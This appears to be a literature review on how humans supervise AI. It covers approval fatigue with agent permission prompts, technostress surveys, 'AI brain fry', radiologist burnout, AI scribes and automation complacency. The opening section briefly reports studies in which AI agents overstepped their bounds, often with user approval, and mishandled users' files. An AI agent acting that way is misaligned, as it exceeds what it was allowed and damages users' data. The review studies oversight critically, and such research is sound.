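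A smaller experiment suggests that people can approve the wrong things even when they face few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and getting them to the airport. The study took about 15 minutes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant overstepped its bounds. Eighteen decisions seem too few to wear anyone out, but the participants may not have cared much about an imaginary trip, or may not have recognised that the actions went too far.

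#### Requests that are hard to judge

Reading an approval request carefully helps only if the request shows what will happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. A programmer would have to open the file to judge the request, and that takes far longer than reading the line.

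That paper collects 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to the failure in 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). We can't use these reports to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong, because nobody files a report when it goes well. But better attention alone would not have prevented all of these cases.

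Some people stop reading the requests. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. A single press of that button can be mistaken for trust in the agent for months afterwards. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. How closely the practitioners checked an action depended on its risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The same person might approve a change to a test file without reading it but read every word of a command that touches customer data.

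### Approval and experience

If approval fatigue builds up over months, reviewers should become more lenient as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews.

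General leniency doesn't seem to explain the change, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. The submissions didn't get smaller either. Yu, Jia and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned from good experiences to trust the agents, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they approved out of habit. They favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

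This argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers mostly comment on what they want changed, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully she reads. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time the code spent waiting and doesn't show how long anyone looked at it. Yu, Jia and colleagues also didn't measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The agents received updates during the study. Only about half the reviewers became more lenient, and 28% became stricter.

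Experienced users of Claude Code also approve actions automatically more often, but they interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

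The interpretation is plausible. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described similar ways of working. They also listed forbidden commands in advance and planned the work with the agent. A programmer who has done both may have good reason to let the agent proceed without asking.

However, interruptions increase by only four percentage points, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People who approve each step can correct the agent when it asks, but those who have turned off the requests have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people watched no more closely. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude, which classified the reasons, attributed 32% to missing technical context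 or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone.

To tell whether the experienced users supervise well, Anthropic would have to know which harmful actions they stopped and which they missed. The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time, and those who dislike the tool or have a bad accident with it may never reach 750 sessions.

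Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. Agents' actions showed some human involvement 87% of the time on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures cover actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

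## Does working with AI cause technostress?

People who report more stress from AI also tend to report more anxiety, but research has not yet shown that working with AI causes it. Most studies surveyed people only once, and few of them focused on people who check an AI's output.

### From demand to strain

Lițan (2025), in *The Impact of Technostress Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the transactional theory of stress, in which people's reactions depend on how they judge their situation. For example, a clinic might introduce AI-drafted replies for a doctor who answers 40 patient messages a day. She judges whether the drafts matter to her, perhaps because patients will blame her for a wrong reply, and whether she has the time and knowledge to check them. If the task seems to demand more time or knowledge than she has, she feels stress and tries to cope.

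Researchers use the word "strain" for the harm that follows if a worker can't cope. It includes exhaustion, anxiety and lower job satisfaction. Sapkota and colleagues also list resigned or non-compliant use of the technology.

The doctor can cope by changing the demand, for instance by asking the clinic to show drafts only when she requests them. She can also cope by judging the demand differently, for instance by deciding that the drafts are probably fine. Deciding this may relieve her stress without making the drafts any safer, so low stress doesn't necessarily mean that a supervisor is being careful.

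According to another theory, the job demand-control model, high demands cause more stress when people have little control over their work. It predicts that the call-centre representatives whose employer made them verify every pre-filled form would feel more stress than the doctors who could ignore a draft and start from a blank page. However, the studies of these two groups did not compare their stress.

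### The technostress questionnaire

The standard technostress questionnaire is older than generative AI. Tarafdar, Qiang and colleagues (2007, *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*) identified several ways in which computers create stress and surveyed users in 223 organisations. Users with more technostress were less productive and had more role stress, which comes from having too much to do in a job or facing conflicting expectations. Both findings are based on survey answers, so people who felt overwhelmed may simply have judged their own work more harshly.

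Ragu-Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations*, developed a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with a series of statements. *Psychometric properties of telepressure measures in the workplace and private life* gives a sample statement for each of the five technostress creators. When Ragu-Nathan and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 608 computer users, people with higher scores for the five creators were less satisfied with their jobs and less committed to their employers.

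| Creator | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Overload | "I am forced by this technology to work much faster" |
| Invasion | "I feel my personal life is being invaded by this technology" |
| Complexity | "I do not know enough about this technology to handle my job satisfactorily" |
| Insecurity | "I have to constantly update my skills to avoid being replaced" |
| Uncertainty | "There are constant changes in computer software in our organization" |

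The questionnaire also covers technostress inhibitors, which are things an organisation does to reduce the stress. According to *The Moderating Effects of Technostress Inhibitors on Techno-Stressors and Employee's Well-Being*, the questionnaire has 11 statements about inhibitors, covering help with learning the technology, technical support, and involving staff when the technology is introduced. Examples in a study of Chilean kindergarten directors include clear documentation and a responsive help desk.

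The statements don't fit every job. *Digitalization in Urology*, a study of hospital doctors, left out the statements on invasion because the doctors work shifts, and those on insecurity because they rarely worry about losing their jobs to colleagues with better technical skills. It also left out technical support, since hospitals usually have no help desk for users.

Supervising AI creates further demands that the questionnaire may miss. For example, high-speed train drivers may suddenly have to take back control from an AI in an emergency, which Sapkota and colleagues argue doesn't fit neatly under any of the established technostress creators. Based on the 66 articles they reviewed, they propose five additional stressors: unpredictable AI behaviour, loss of autonomy, ethical conflict, weaker social ties at work, and disrupted careers. The first two seem especially relevant to a supervisor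 who is responsible for a system she can't predict or overrule. But 11 of the articles were conceptual, and the review did not combine the others to estimate how much each stressor matters.

### AI technostress, anxiety and depression

For *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (2025), Lițan recruited 217 Romanian adults online between December 2024 and February 2025. She gave them the standard technostress questionnaire, applied to AI, and a questionnaire about symptoms of anxiety and depression. People who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on technostress scored on average 0.34 standard deviations higher on anxiety, or about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and 0.31 standard deviations higher on depression. Differences in technostress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and 10% of the variation in depression.

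The table shows the results for each technostress creator. The average answer is the average total divided by the number of statements, on a scale from 1 (total disagreement) to 5 (total agreement).

| Creator | Average answer | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Invasion | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Complexity | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
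| Insecurity | 1.9 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The average answer was below the midpoint of 3 for every technostress creator, so on the whole these people did not say that AI was causing them stress. They agreed most with the statements about constant change (uncertainty), but these had almost no correlation with anxiety or depression. Nurses in *Technostress Creators and Inhibitors* (2026), a survey about workplace technology, also rated uncertainty highest, at 3.6 out of 5, and rated invasion lowest, at about 2.3.

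The wording of the statements may explain this pattern. A calm person can agree that the software keeps changing, because that is a fact about her workplace, but someone who agrees that technology is invading her personal life is already reporting some distress. We would expect this second answer to correlate with anxiety even if AI had not caused the anxiety.

Anxiety could also cause technostress, since anxious people may be quicker to see AI as a threat to their jobs. Or a general tendency to worry could raise both scores. If that tendency correlated at 0.55 with both technostress and anxiety, the two would correlate at about 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55) even if neither affected the other.

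Lițan reports that her statistical model, in which technostress predicts anxiety and depression, fits the data well. This means the model is compatible with the correlations, but a model in which anxiety and depression predict technostress could fit them about as well. Lițan accepts that her findings show associations rather than causes. She also describes the outcomes as disorders, although a symptom questionnaire can't establish a diagnosis.

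We can learn even less about supervisors from these results, because participants only had to be Romanian citizens aged 18 to 65 who could understand a written text. They included 40 students and a few people who were unemployed or retired, and some may never have used AI at work. The ages, dates and reliability figures in Lițan's paper on quality of life match those in this study, so it seems to use the same 217 people and doesn't provide independent confirmation.

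### From technostress to overload

Many papers assume that overload causes stress. Hashmi, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) propose the reverse in *How technostress creators are associated with cognitive overload*. They suggest that technostress exhausts people emotionally and that this exhaustion leaves them overloaded. They surveyed 452 students at six universities in Guangzhou, China, in two waves two weeks apart. They asked about study technology in general, not AI specifically.

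Students who scored one standard deviation higher on technostress scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on exhaustion. After adjusting for technostress, those who scored one standard deviation higher on exhaustion scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on cognitive overload. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.18 between technostress and overload through exhaustion. The direct link was 0.21, so exhaustion would account for almost half of the total.

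This calculation assumes that Hashmi and colleagues have the order right, but overload could just as plausibly lead to exhaustion in students. Two waves can help establish the order if researchers measure everything both times and examine which change comes first. Measuring some things two weeks after others doesn't establish it, because a student who was overloaded in the second wave may have been overloaded all along. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that longitudinal studies or experiments still need to confirm the role of exhaustion.

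The questionnaires also overlap. One technostress statement is "I feel like I am drowning in information", and one cognitive overload statement is about often feeling overwhelmed by the amount of information. A student who agrees with the first will almost certainly agree with the second, so part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice. Neither statement measures cognitive load during a particular task.

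Hashmi and colleagues checked whether a single factor dominated the answers. The largest factor accounted for 35% of the variation, below the usual threshold of 50%. This is weak reassurance, because a habit of answering questions in a similar way could account for far less than 50% of the variation and still produce much of a correlation of 0.4.

### Nine weeks of AI use

Jiang, Liu and Gu (2026), in *Autonomous enhancement or emotional depletion?*, studied a situation closer to supervising AI at work. They followed 285 Chinese finance employees who used AI in their daily work, surveying them four times at three-week intervals. They expected AI use to have two opposite effects. It might make employees feel more competent and in control, which would encourage them to innovate, but it might also exhaust them emotionally, which would lead them to withdraw from their work.

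Both predictions received some support. Employees who used AI more later reported more self-determination (coefficient 0.40) and more emotional exhaustion (0.21). Self-determination in turn predicted innovation, and exhaustion predicted disengagement. AI may therefore both benefit and tire the same person, so a study that measures only one effect would be incomplete.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the exhaustion to technostress in their abstract, but they did not measure technostress. They asked employees whether they agreed with statements such as "Work exhausts me", which doesn't mention AI. Heavy workloads may have exhausted employees and also led them to turn to AI for help.

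Measuring AI use before exhaustion doesn't rule out this explanation. The reported models adjust for gender, age, education and years of work, but not for how exhausted each person already was. Exhaustion in the first survey correlated 0.80 with exhaustion in the last, so people's relative levels barely changed in nine weeks, leaving little change for AI to explain. AI use in the first survey correlated 0.31 with exhaustion in the last, while exhaustion in the first correlated 0.25 with AI use in the last.

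Oddly, employees who were more exhausted also reported more innovation, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.48. Perhaps ambitious employees innovate more, use AI more and tire themselves out. Some respondents may also have agreed with statements regardless of their content, which would create positive correlations between almost all the measures.

It is also unclear how much AI use affects disengagement through exhaustion. Jiang and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0.124, but multiplying their estimates for the two steps, from AI use to exhaustion and from exhaustion to disengagement, gives only about 0.054. Including exhaustion in the model reduced the link between AI use and disengagement from 0.133 to 0.112, a difference of only 0.021. These methods don't always give identical results in models of repeated measurements, but here the largest figure is about six times the smallest.

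Of the 492 people who took the first survey, only 285 remained in the final analysis. Jiang and colleagues removed many for invalid answers, and others did not complete the later surveys. If the most exhausted employees were more likely to drop out, the study would understate exhaustion. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

### Experiments on stress

An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effect of a heavy workload. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes several studies in which people worked with AI, but these measured outcomes other than stress. In one experiment, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those randomly given access to ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, with work that evaluators rated about 18% higher. These results don't show whether they found the work less stressful or felt uneasy about how quickly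 a machine could do it.

Researchers could add questions about stress to trials they already run. UC San Diego Health, for example, gave some doctors AI drafts immediately and others three weeks later, so the second group could have served as a comparison for those three weeks. If stress had risen only among doctors with drafts, the drafts would have been a likely cause. Such a trial could also show that AI relieves stress, which a questionnaire of complaints about technology can't do.

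However, three weeks might be too short. Doctors could find an unfamiliar tool stressful at first and then get used to it. Fear of losing their jobs might build up over years, and it could affect both groups, since all the doctors would know that the hospital was introducing AI. A trial that randomly assigns access within one hospital is therefore better at detecting the stress of using a tool than the stress of living through a technological change.

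Bodily measurements would help with the problem of people who agree with every statement. But a doctor concentrating on a hard case could have the same heart rate as one who is distressed. Researchers would still need to ask doctors how they felt, and ideally measure them both at work and at rest.

### Demands as challenges

People can experience a demand as a challenge that helps them learn and perform better. Researchers call this techno-eustress, as opposed to harmful techno-distress. A programmer who has to learn how to direct coding agents may enjoy it if she has time to experiment, and dread it if she has a deadline the next day.

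Lițan's results on quality of life provide some evidence of this. Stronger agreement that AI was constantly changing was indirectly linked to a better quality of life, through positive emotions. The standardised effect was small (0.073), and its confidence interval (0.004 to 0.143) only just excluded zero. Still, constant change is supposed to be a source of stress, so the link would be expected to be negative. Technostress affected quality of life in this study only indirectly, through people's emotions.

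In the study of finance employees, AI use was almost twice as strongly linked to self-determination as to exhaustion. The statements about self-determination mentioned AI, as in "After using AI, I feel competent and efficient", while those about exhaustion concerned work in general. This probably made the link to self-determination look stronger, so the gap may not mean that the benefits of AI use outweigh the harms.

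### Confidence with technology

People who feel confident with technology seem to cope better. In *Technostress and exhaustion as threats to work engagement*, Dansa, Lentor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 employees of South African banks at a single point in time, asking about technology in general. Employees with more technostress were considerably more exhausted (standardised path coefficient 0.65) and less engaged with their work (−0.32).

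The link between technostress and lower engagement was weaker among more confident employees. If the scores were standardised in the usual way, the path coefficient was about −0.61 for employees one standard deviation below average in confidence and close to zero (−0.03) for those one standard deviation above.

Dansa and colleagues conclude that confidence does not prevent exhaustion, but the path model they report can't test this because technostress is its only predictor of exhaustion. They found that confidence did not significantly change the link between exhaustion and lower engagement. This suggests that confidence may help people who face demanding technology but do little for those who are already exhausted.

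Confidence could also be a result of low stress. Employees who have had few problems with their software will probably feel both calm and competent. AI might also increase confidence directly. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi mention a study of 300 people who offer support in an online community. Those who received AI feedback on their messages reported feeling more capable.

However, a supervisor's confidence is valuable only if it reflects an ability to find mistakes. A doctor may feel confident because she knows where to look in the chart, or because she has never noticed an error in a draft. She would probably report little stress in either case.

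### Support from employers

Support from an employer also goes with a weaker link between exhaustion and poor health. In *Twin Threats in Digital Workplace*, Malik, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 252 managers and mid-level employees in Pakistani manufacturing about technology and work pressure. Employees who were more exhausted reported more harm to their health, such as disturbed sleep and low mood. The standardised coefficient for this link was about 0.74 when support from the organisation was one standard deviation below average, 0.61 when it was average, and 0.48 when it was one standard deviation above.

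Most of the link therefore remained even with good support. In this model, exhaustion came from having too much work and too little time, while technostress led to a different kind of strain, caused by using computers. Satisfaction with the technology weakened the link between that strain and poor health by a similar amount. Both results come from a single survey, and healthier employees may have viewed their employer and its software more favorably.

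Managers' enthusiasm for AI is a less certain remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that AI use was less strongly linked to exhaustion when leaders openly supported AI and used it themselves, though they describe the difference as modest. Yet employees with such leaders tended to be more exhausted overall (correlations of 0.32 to 0.36). Leaders who promote AI may also push their staff to do more with it, or leaders of exhausted teams may turn to AI for help.

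Employers can also train people to handle stress. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience programmes, which found a small average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.26 soon after training but only 0.07 at later follow-ups. These programmes were not specific to AI. Such a course might help a doctor with too many drafts to check feel better, but it would not reduce the number of drafts.

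## Is overseeing AI more exhausting than using it?

The technostress surveys asked about AI or technology in general, so they can't show whether checking AI output tires people more than using AI in other ways. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, comes closer to answering this. It reports a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies, conducted by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. Workers who had to monitor AI closely reported more mental strain.

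### The question about brain fry

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), Bedard and colleagues asked people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. They call this fatigue "AI brain fry." Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. Participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

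The question combines a symptom with its cause. A worker who is exhausted after a day with AI might have been just as tired after a day of spreadsheets, but the definition encourages her to blame the AI. Because the question includes the word "ever", someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who feels this way every day. The question also covers both use and oversight, so the 14% doesn't show which is more tiring.

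The rate was about 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 5% or 6% in legal departments. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports a rate of around 9% for managers and leaders. Lawyers presumably have to check AI output carefully, so their low rate is a little surprising if oversight is the main cause. But they may use AI less intensively, and the survey probably included few of them.

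### High and low oversight

Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed little. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of work that needs more monitoring than letting an agent complete administrative tasks. Because both groups used AI, the comparison doesn't show whether overseeing AI is more tiring than doing the same work without it.

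These percentages compare questionnaire scores, so they depend on how researchers number the scale. Suppose the low-oversight group averages 2.5 on a fatigue scale from 1 to 5 and the high-oversight group averages 2.8, a difference of 12%. If the researchers numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.5 and 1.8, a difference of 20%. To judge whether the gap is large, we would need to know how much individual scores vary.

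Strain was also higher among workers who said AI had increased their workload. Bedard and colleagues, quoted by ITPro, write that oversight and added work together increase an employee's "sphere of accountability", because the employee has to follow more outcomes from more tools in the same amount of time. If oversight and added work often occur together, the added work could explain a difference that seems to come from oversight.

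Suppose fatigue averages 3.2 among workers who say AI has increased their workload and 2.2 among the rest, regardless of how much AI they oversee. If AI has increased the workload of 30% of workers who do little oversight and 60% of those who do a lot, average fatigue will be 2.5 in the first group and 2.8 in the second. Oversight would then appear to raise fatigue by 12% even though it had no effect. Adjusting for workload would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people rate their own workload imprecisely and jobs with more oversight may also be harder in other ways.

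Some features of the workplace were more strongly linked to fatigue than oversight was. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* reports that fatigue scores were 28% lower among employees who felt their organisation valued work-life balance, and 15% lower among those whose managers made time for questions about AI. Scores were 12% higher among those who felt their organisation expected more of them because of AI. Good employers may protect people from fatigue, but exhausted people may also judge their employers, and perhaps their AI tools, more harshly.

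Using AI is also hard to separate from overseeing it. One finance director in the survey had gone back and forth with AI, reframing ideas and synthesising data, until the director could no longer tell whether the result made sense. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, distinguishes the burden of assuring quality from the mental effort of filtering and refining the AI's suggestions, which includes prompting it repeatedly. By this distinction, at least part of the director's exhaustion came from using AI.

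Waiting for AI and switching between tasks may also be tiring. CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* quotes Jack Downey, a consultant who builds automation systems with AI. His AI tasks can take five seconds, fifty seconds or five minutes, so he keeps several windows open and constantly switches between them. This could exhaust him even if he never had to check the results.

### Errors, resignations and the number of tools

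According to Search Engine Journal, workers who reported brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue, 11% higher on minor errors and 39% higher on major errors than those who didn't. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* describes minor errors as easy to correct and major ones as affecting safety, outcomes or significant decisions.

Workers could report only the errors they knew about, so self-reports can miss faulty outputs that a supervisor approved without noticing, which are the failures supervision is meant to prevent. In the simulation of AI-drafted replies, for example, nearly all the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. The errors could also have caused the exhaustion, rather than the reverse, since making and repairing a serious mistake is exhausting.

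Among workers with brain fry, 34% actively intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. If all 1,488 respondents used AI, about 208 of them reported brain fry, and the nine-point gap would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if the sample were random. The margin would be larger if fewer respondents used AI.

People with two AI tools reported higher productivity than people with one, and those with three reported slightly higher productivity still. Reported productivity was lower among people with four or more. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* presents three tools as the limit, but the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone who added a fourth. Workers with complicated jobs may need more tools and still feel less productive. The number of tools is also a poor measure of how much oversight they need,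 since one tool might tidy up emails while another runs several agents.

The Decoder points out that BCG advises companies on AI projects. This gives BCG little reason to exaggerate AI's harms in general, but BCG benefits if companies believe that AI works well only once they have reorganised around it, because consultancies sell help with such changes. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business* mentions BCG's rule that companies should put 70% of their AI effort into people and the rest into algorithms and technology.

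### Acute fatigue and burnout

In the survey, workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue.

The World Health Organization defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed (cited in Parikh and Lexa, 2026, *Radiologist burnout*). People with burnout feel exhausted, become negative or cynical about their jobs, and are less effective at work. Acute mental fatigue comes from pushing attention and working memory too hard, and it should ease with rest. The finance director stopped for the day and returned to the work the next morning. Someone with burnout might still dread opening her laptop after a week's holiday.

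AI could therefore reduce burnout and increase fatigue in the same person. If it fills in a worker's expense forms and she spends the time saved comparing three drafts of a strategy, she may like her job more but finish the day more tired. Gabriella Kellerman, a co-author of the survey, told UNLEASH that companies that look only for signs of burnout will miss brain fry. UNLEASH also reports that people with brain fry did not have burnout, but this is very unlikely to be true of all of them.

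The lower burnout scores are no better evidence of causation than the higher fatigue scores. People who can hand their dullest tasks to AI probably already have more control over their work, so the job demand-control model would predict less stress for them even without AI. Daily fatigue may also turn into burnout after months, which a single survey can't detect.

### Burnout among Chinese radiologists

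An earlier and larger survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), linked AI use to more burnout. It surveyed 6,726 radiologists across China between May and October 2023, with a response rate of 89%. It compared the 3,017 who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images with those who rarely or never did. Burnout was measured with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Radiologists counted as burned out if they scored high for emotional exhaustion or for depersonalisation, which means becoming detached from the people one serves.

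The AI users also worked longer hours and read more images, so Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike in workload, age, type of hospital and other respects. The table gives medians for hours and images.

| | AI users | Others | AI users, weighted | Others, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 45 | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Images read per day | 131 | 100 | 120 | 112 |
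| Burnout | 42.9% | 37.3% | 40.9% | 38.6% |

Weighting removed more than half of the difference in burnout, which fell from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3. After weighting, AI users still had slightly longer hours and more images, so workload might explain some of the remaining difference. However, the odds of burnout were 20% higher among AI users (95% confidence interval 10% to 30%) in a model that also adjusted for workload and other factors. The link also held when Liu and colleagues replaced their overall workload score with its separate components. Longer hours therefore probably don't explain all of the remaining difference.

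Burnout was also more common among heavier users. Compared with radiologists who rarely or never used AI, regular users had 17% higher odds of burnout and consistent users had 39% higher odds. This could be because AI causes burnout or, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because exhausted radiologists turn to AI for help. They describe the link as particularly pronounced among radiologists with heavy workloads, but the interaction between AI use and workload was not statistically significant.

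Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. Among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, the odds of burnout were 2.5 times as high for consistent users as for those who rarely or never used it, compared with 1.3 times as high among radiologists with high acceptance. Radiologists who distrust the software may check it more or resent having to use it.

The survey asked how often radiologists used AI, not how much they had to check it. Parikh and Lexa describe ways checking could add to the strain. AI systems sometimes mark abnormalities that aren't there, and some radiologists now add a statement to their reports explaining why they disagree. Recent data also suggest that people are more likely to hold a radiologist legally culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Rejecting an AI finding may therefore feel riskier when there is a record of it.

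A second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found the opposite association, with less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Parikh and Lexa suggest that the two surveys may disagree partly because their participants had used AI for different lengths of time. New users might find the software a strain and then get used to it. But some radiologists who found it exhausting may have stopped using it or left radiology, so the remaining long-term users would be more contented.

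### AI note-taking

Trials of AI note-taking provide better evidence of cause and effect. The software, often called an ambient AI scribe, listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then reviews instead of writing it herself. Doctors' workload fell in the trials, which suggests that supervising AI is not always more tiring than doing the work oneself.

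*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies, 13 of them on AI note-taking tools, or scribes. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors' ratings of their task load fell significantly with both scribes, and their work exhaustion fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a smaller trial by Afshar and colleagues (2025), 66 practitioners started using a scribe at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. Their combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62).

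The relief doesn't seem to come only from saving time. In the larger trial, one scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference, yet task load fell slightly more with the second. Correcting a note may be less demanding than writing one. Enthusiasm could also have influenced the ratings, since the doctors knew whether they had a scribe.

Studies without a comparison group report large improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Burnout is thought to result from chronic stress, so such a rapid fall may partly reflect relief or hope rather than recovery. The participants in these studies were mostly volunteers who adopted the technology early. In another of the studies,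 the health system had invested in the company that made the scribe.

Gong and colleagues combine three studies of work exhaustion and find that it fell by an average of 0.35 points. In a new hospital, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. One of the three studies concerned AI-drafted replies to patients, so the average doesn't reflect note-taking alone.

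Other medical AI had less consistent effects on workload. The table shows examples from the review. The studies used different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| What the AI does | Workload without AI | Workload with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts notes of visits | 221 | 118 | 40 clinicians worked both ways |
| Drafts replies to patients | 61 | 47 | 162 doctors, before and after |
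| Supports transfusion decisions | 64.5 | 57.1 | 44 doctors and nurses in a simulation |
| Warns of sepsis in children | 43 | 57 | 40 emergency staff, before and after |

A scribe takes over writing the note, but a sepsis warning takes over very little, because staff still have to examine every child and now have to respond to the alerts as well. Similarly, when radiologists used AI that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, they took 23.1 minutes instead of 15.7 and reported no significant change in workload. Overseeing AI may therefore be tiring mainly when it is added to existing work. This explanation is tentative, because the review includes only three studies of AI that supports clinical decisions and three of AI for radiology, and their results conflict.

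Checking a note is also easier than many other kinds of oversight, such as reviewing a colleague's code, because the doctor can compare the draft with her memory of the conversation she just had.

As with the drafted replies, the lower scores may also mean that doctors checked the notes only lightly. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of verification burden, Gong and colleagues' term for the demand of continuously checking AI output against one's own judgement.

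### Isolating the effect of oversight

None of these studies separates oversight from the other ways AI changes a job. Liu and colleagues adjusted for workload but did not measure oversight. The note-taking trials assigned the tool at random, but the tool both reduced writing and added checking, so the trials show only the combined effect.

An experiment could isolate the effect of oversight by giving everyone the same AI, the same hours and the same amount to read. Suppose each participant receives 60 AI-written summaries in a day. One group has to check all of them against the original documents. A second group checks ten and reads the other summaries and documents without having to look for errors. If the first group is more tired by the evening, the responsibility for finding errors is the likely cause. A third group that writes the summaries itself would show whether checking summaries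 is more tiring than writing them.

The researchers would have to measure fatigue again the next morning, to see whether it had passed, and burnout after several months. They should also plant errors in some of the summaries to identify participants who stop checking, because those participants might otherwise seem to be coping best.

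## Does overload or stress make people over-trust AI?

Overload can make people check less, but experiments don't consistently show that it makes them accept more wrong advice. The evidence on stress is weaker still. Surveys have measured stress and reliance on AI in the same people, but how much people say they rely on AI doesn't show whether they would notice its mistakes.

### Competing tasks

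Parasuraman and Manzey set out the most developed version of the overload hypothesis in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that attention is limited, so when several tasks compete for it, people withdraw some from the task the machine is handling. For example, a doctor may be reading an AI-drafted reply when a nurse asks her a question and a laboratory calls about another patient. Both need an answer from her, while the draft looks finished, so she may not open the chart, or may open it and take in very little.

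The review concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. This fits the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people noticed the machine's failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do. In the model, however, overload isn't enough by itself, because complacency and automation bias also depend on the person and the machine. A busy doctor has little reason to skip checking a draft from software that was wrong five times yesterday. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applies the same idea to medical AI, describing clinicians as least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

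A second review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), supports a broader version of the hypothesis. It covers 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers in several fields, with a focus on health care. It lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the influences on automation bias, because all three strain people's mental resources. It also lists experience, trust and confidence.

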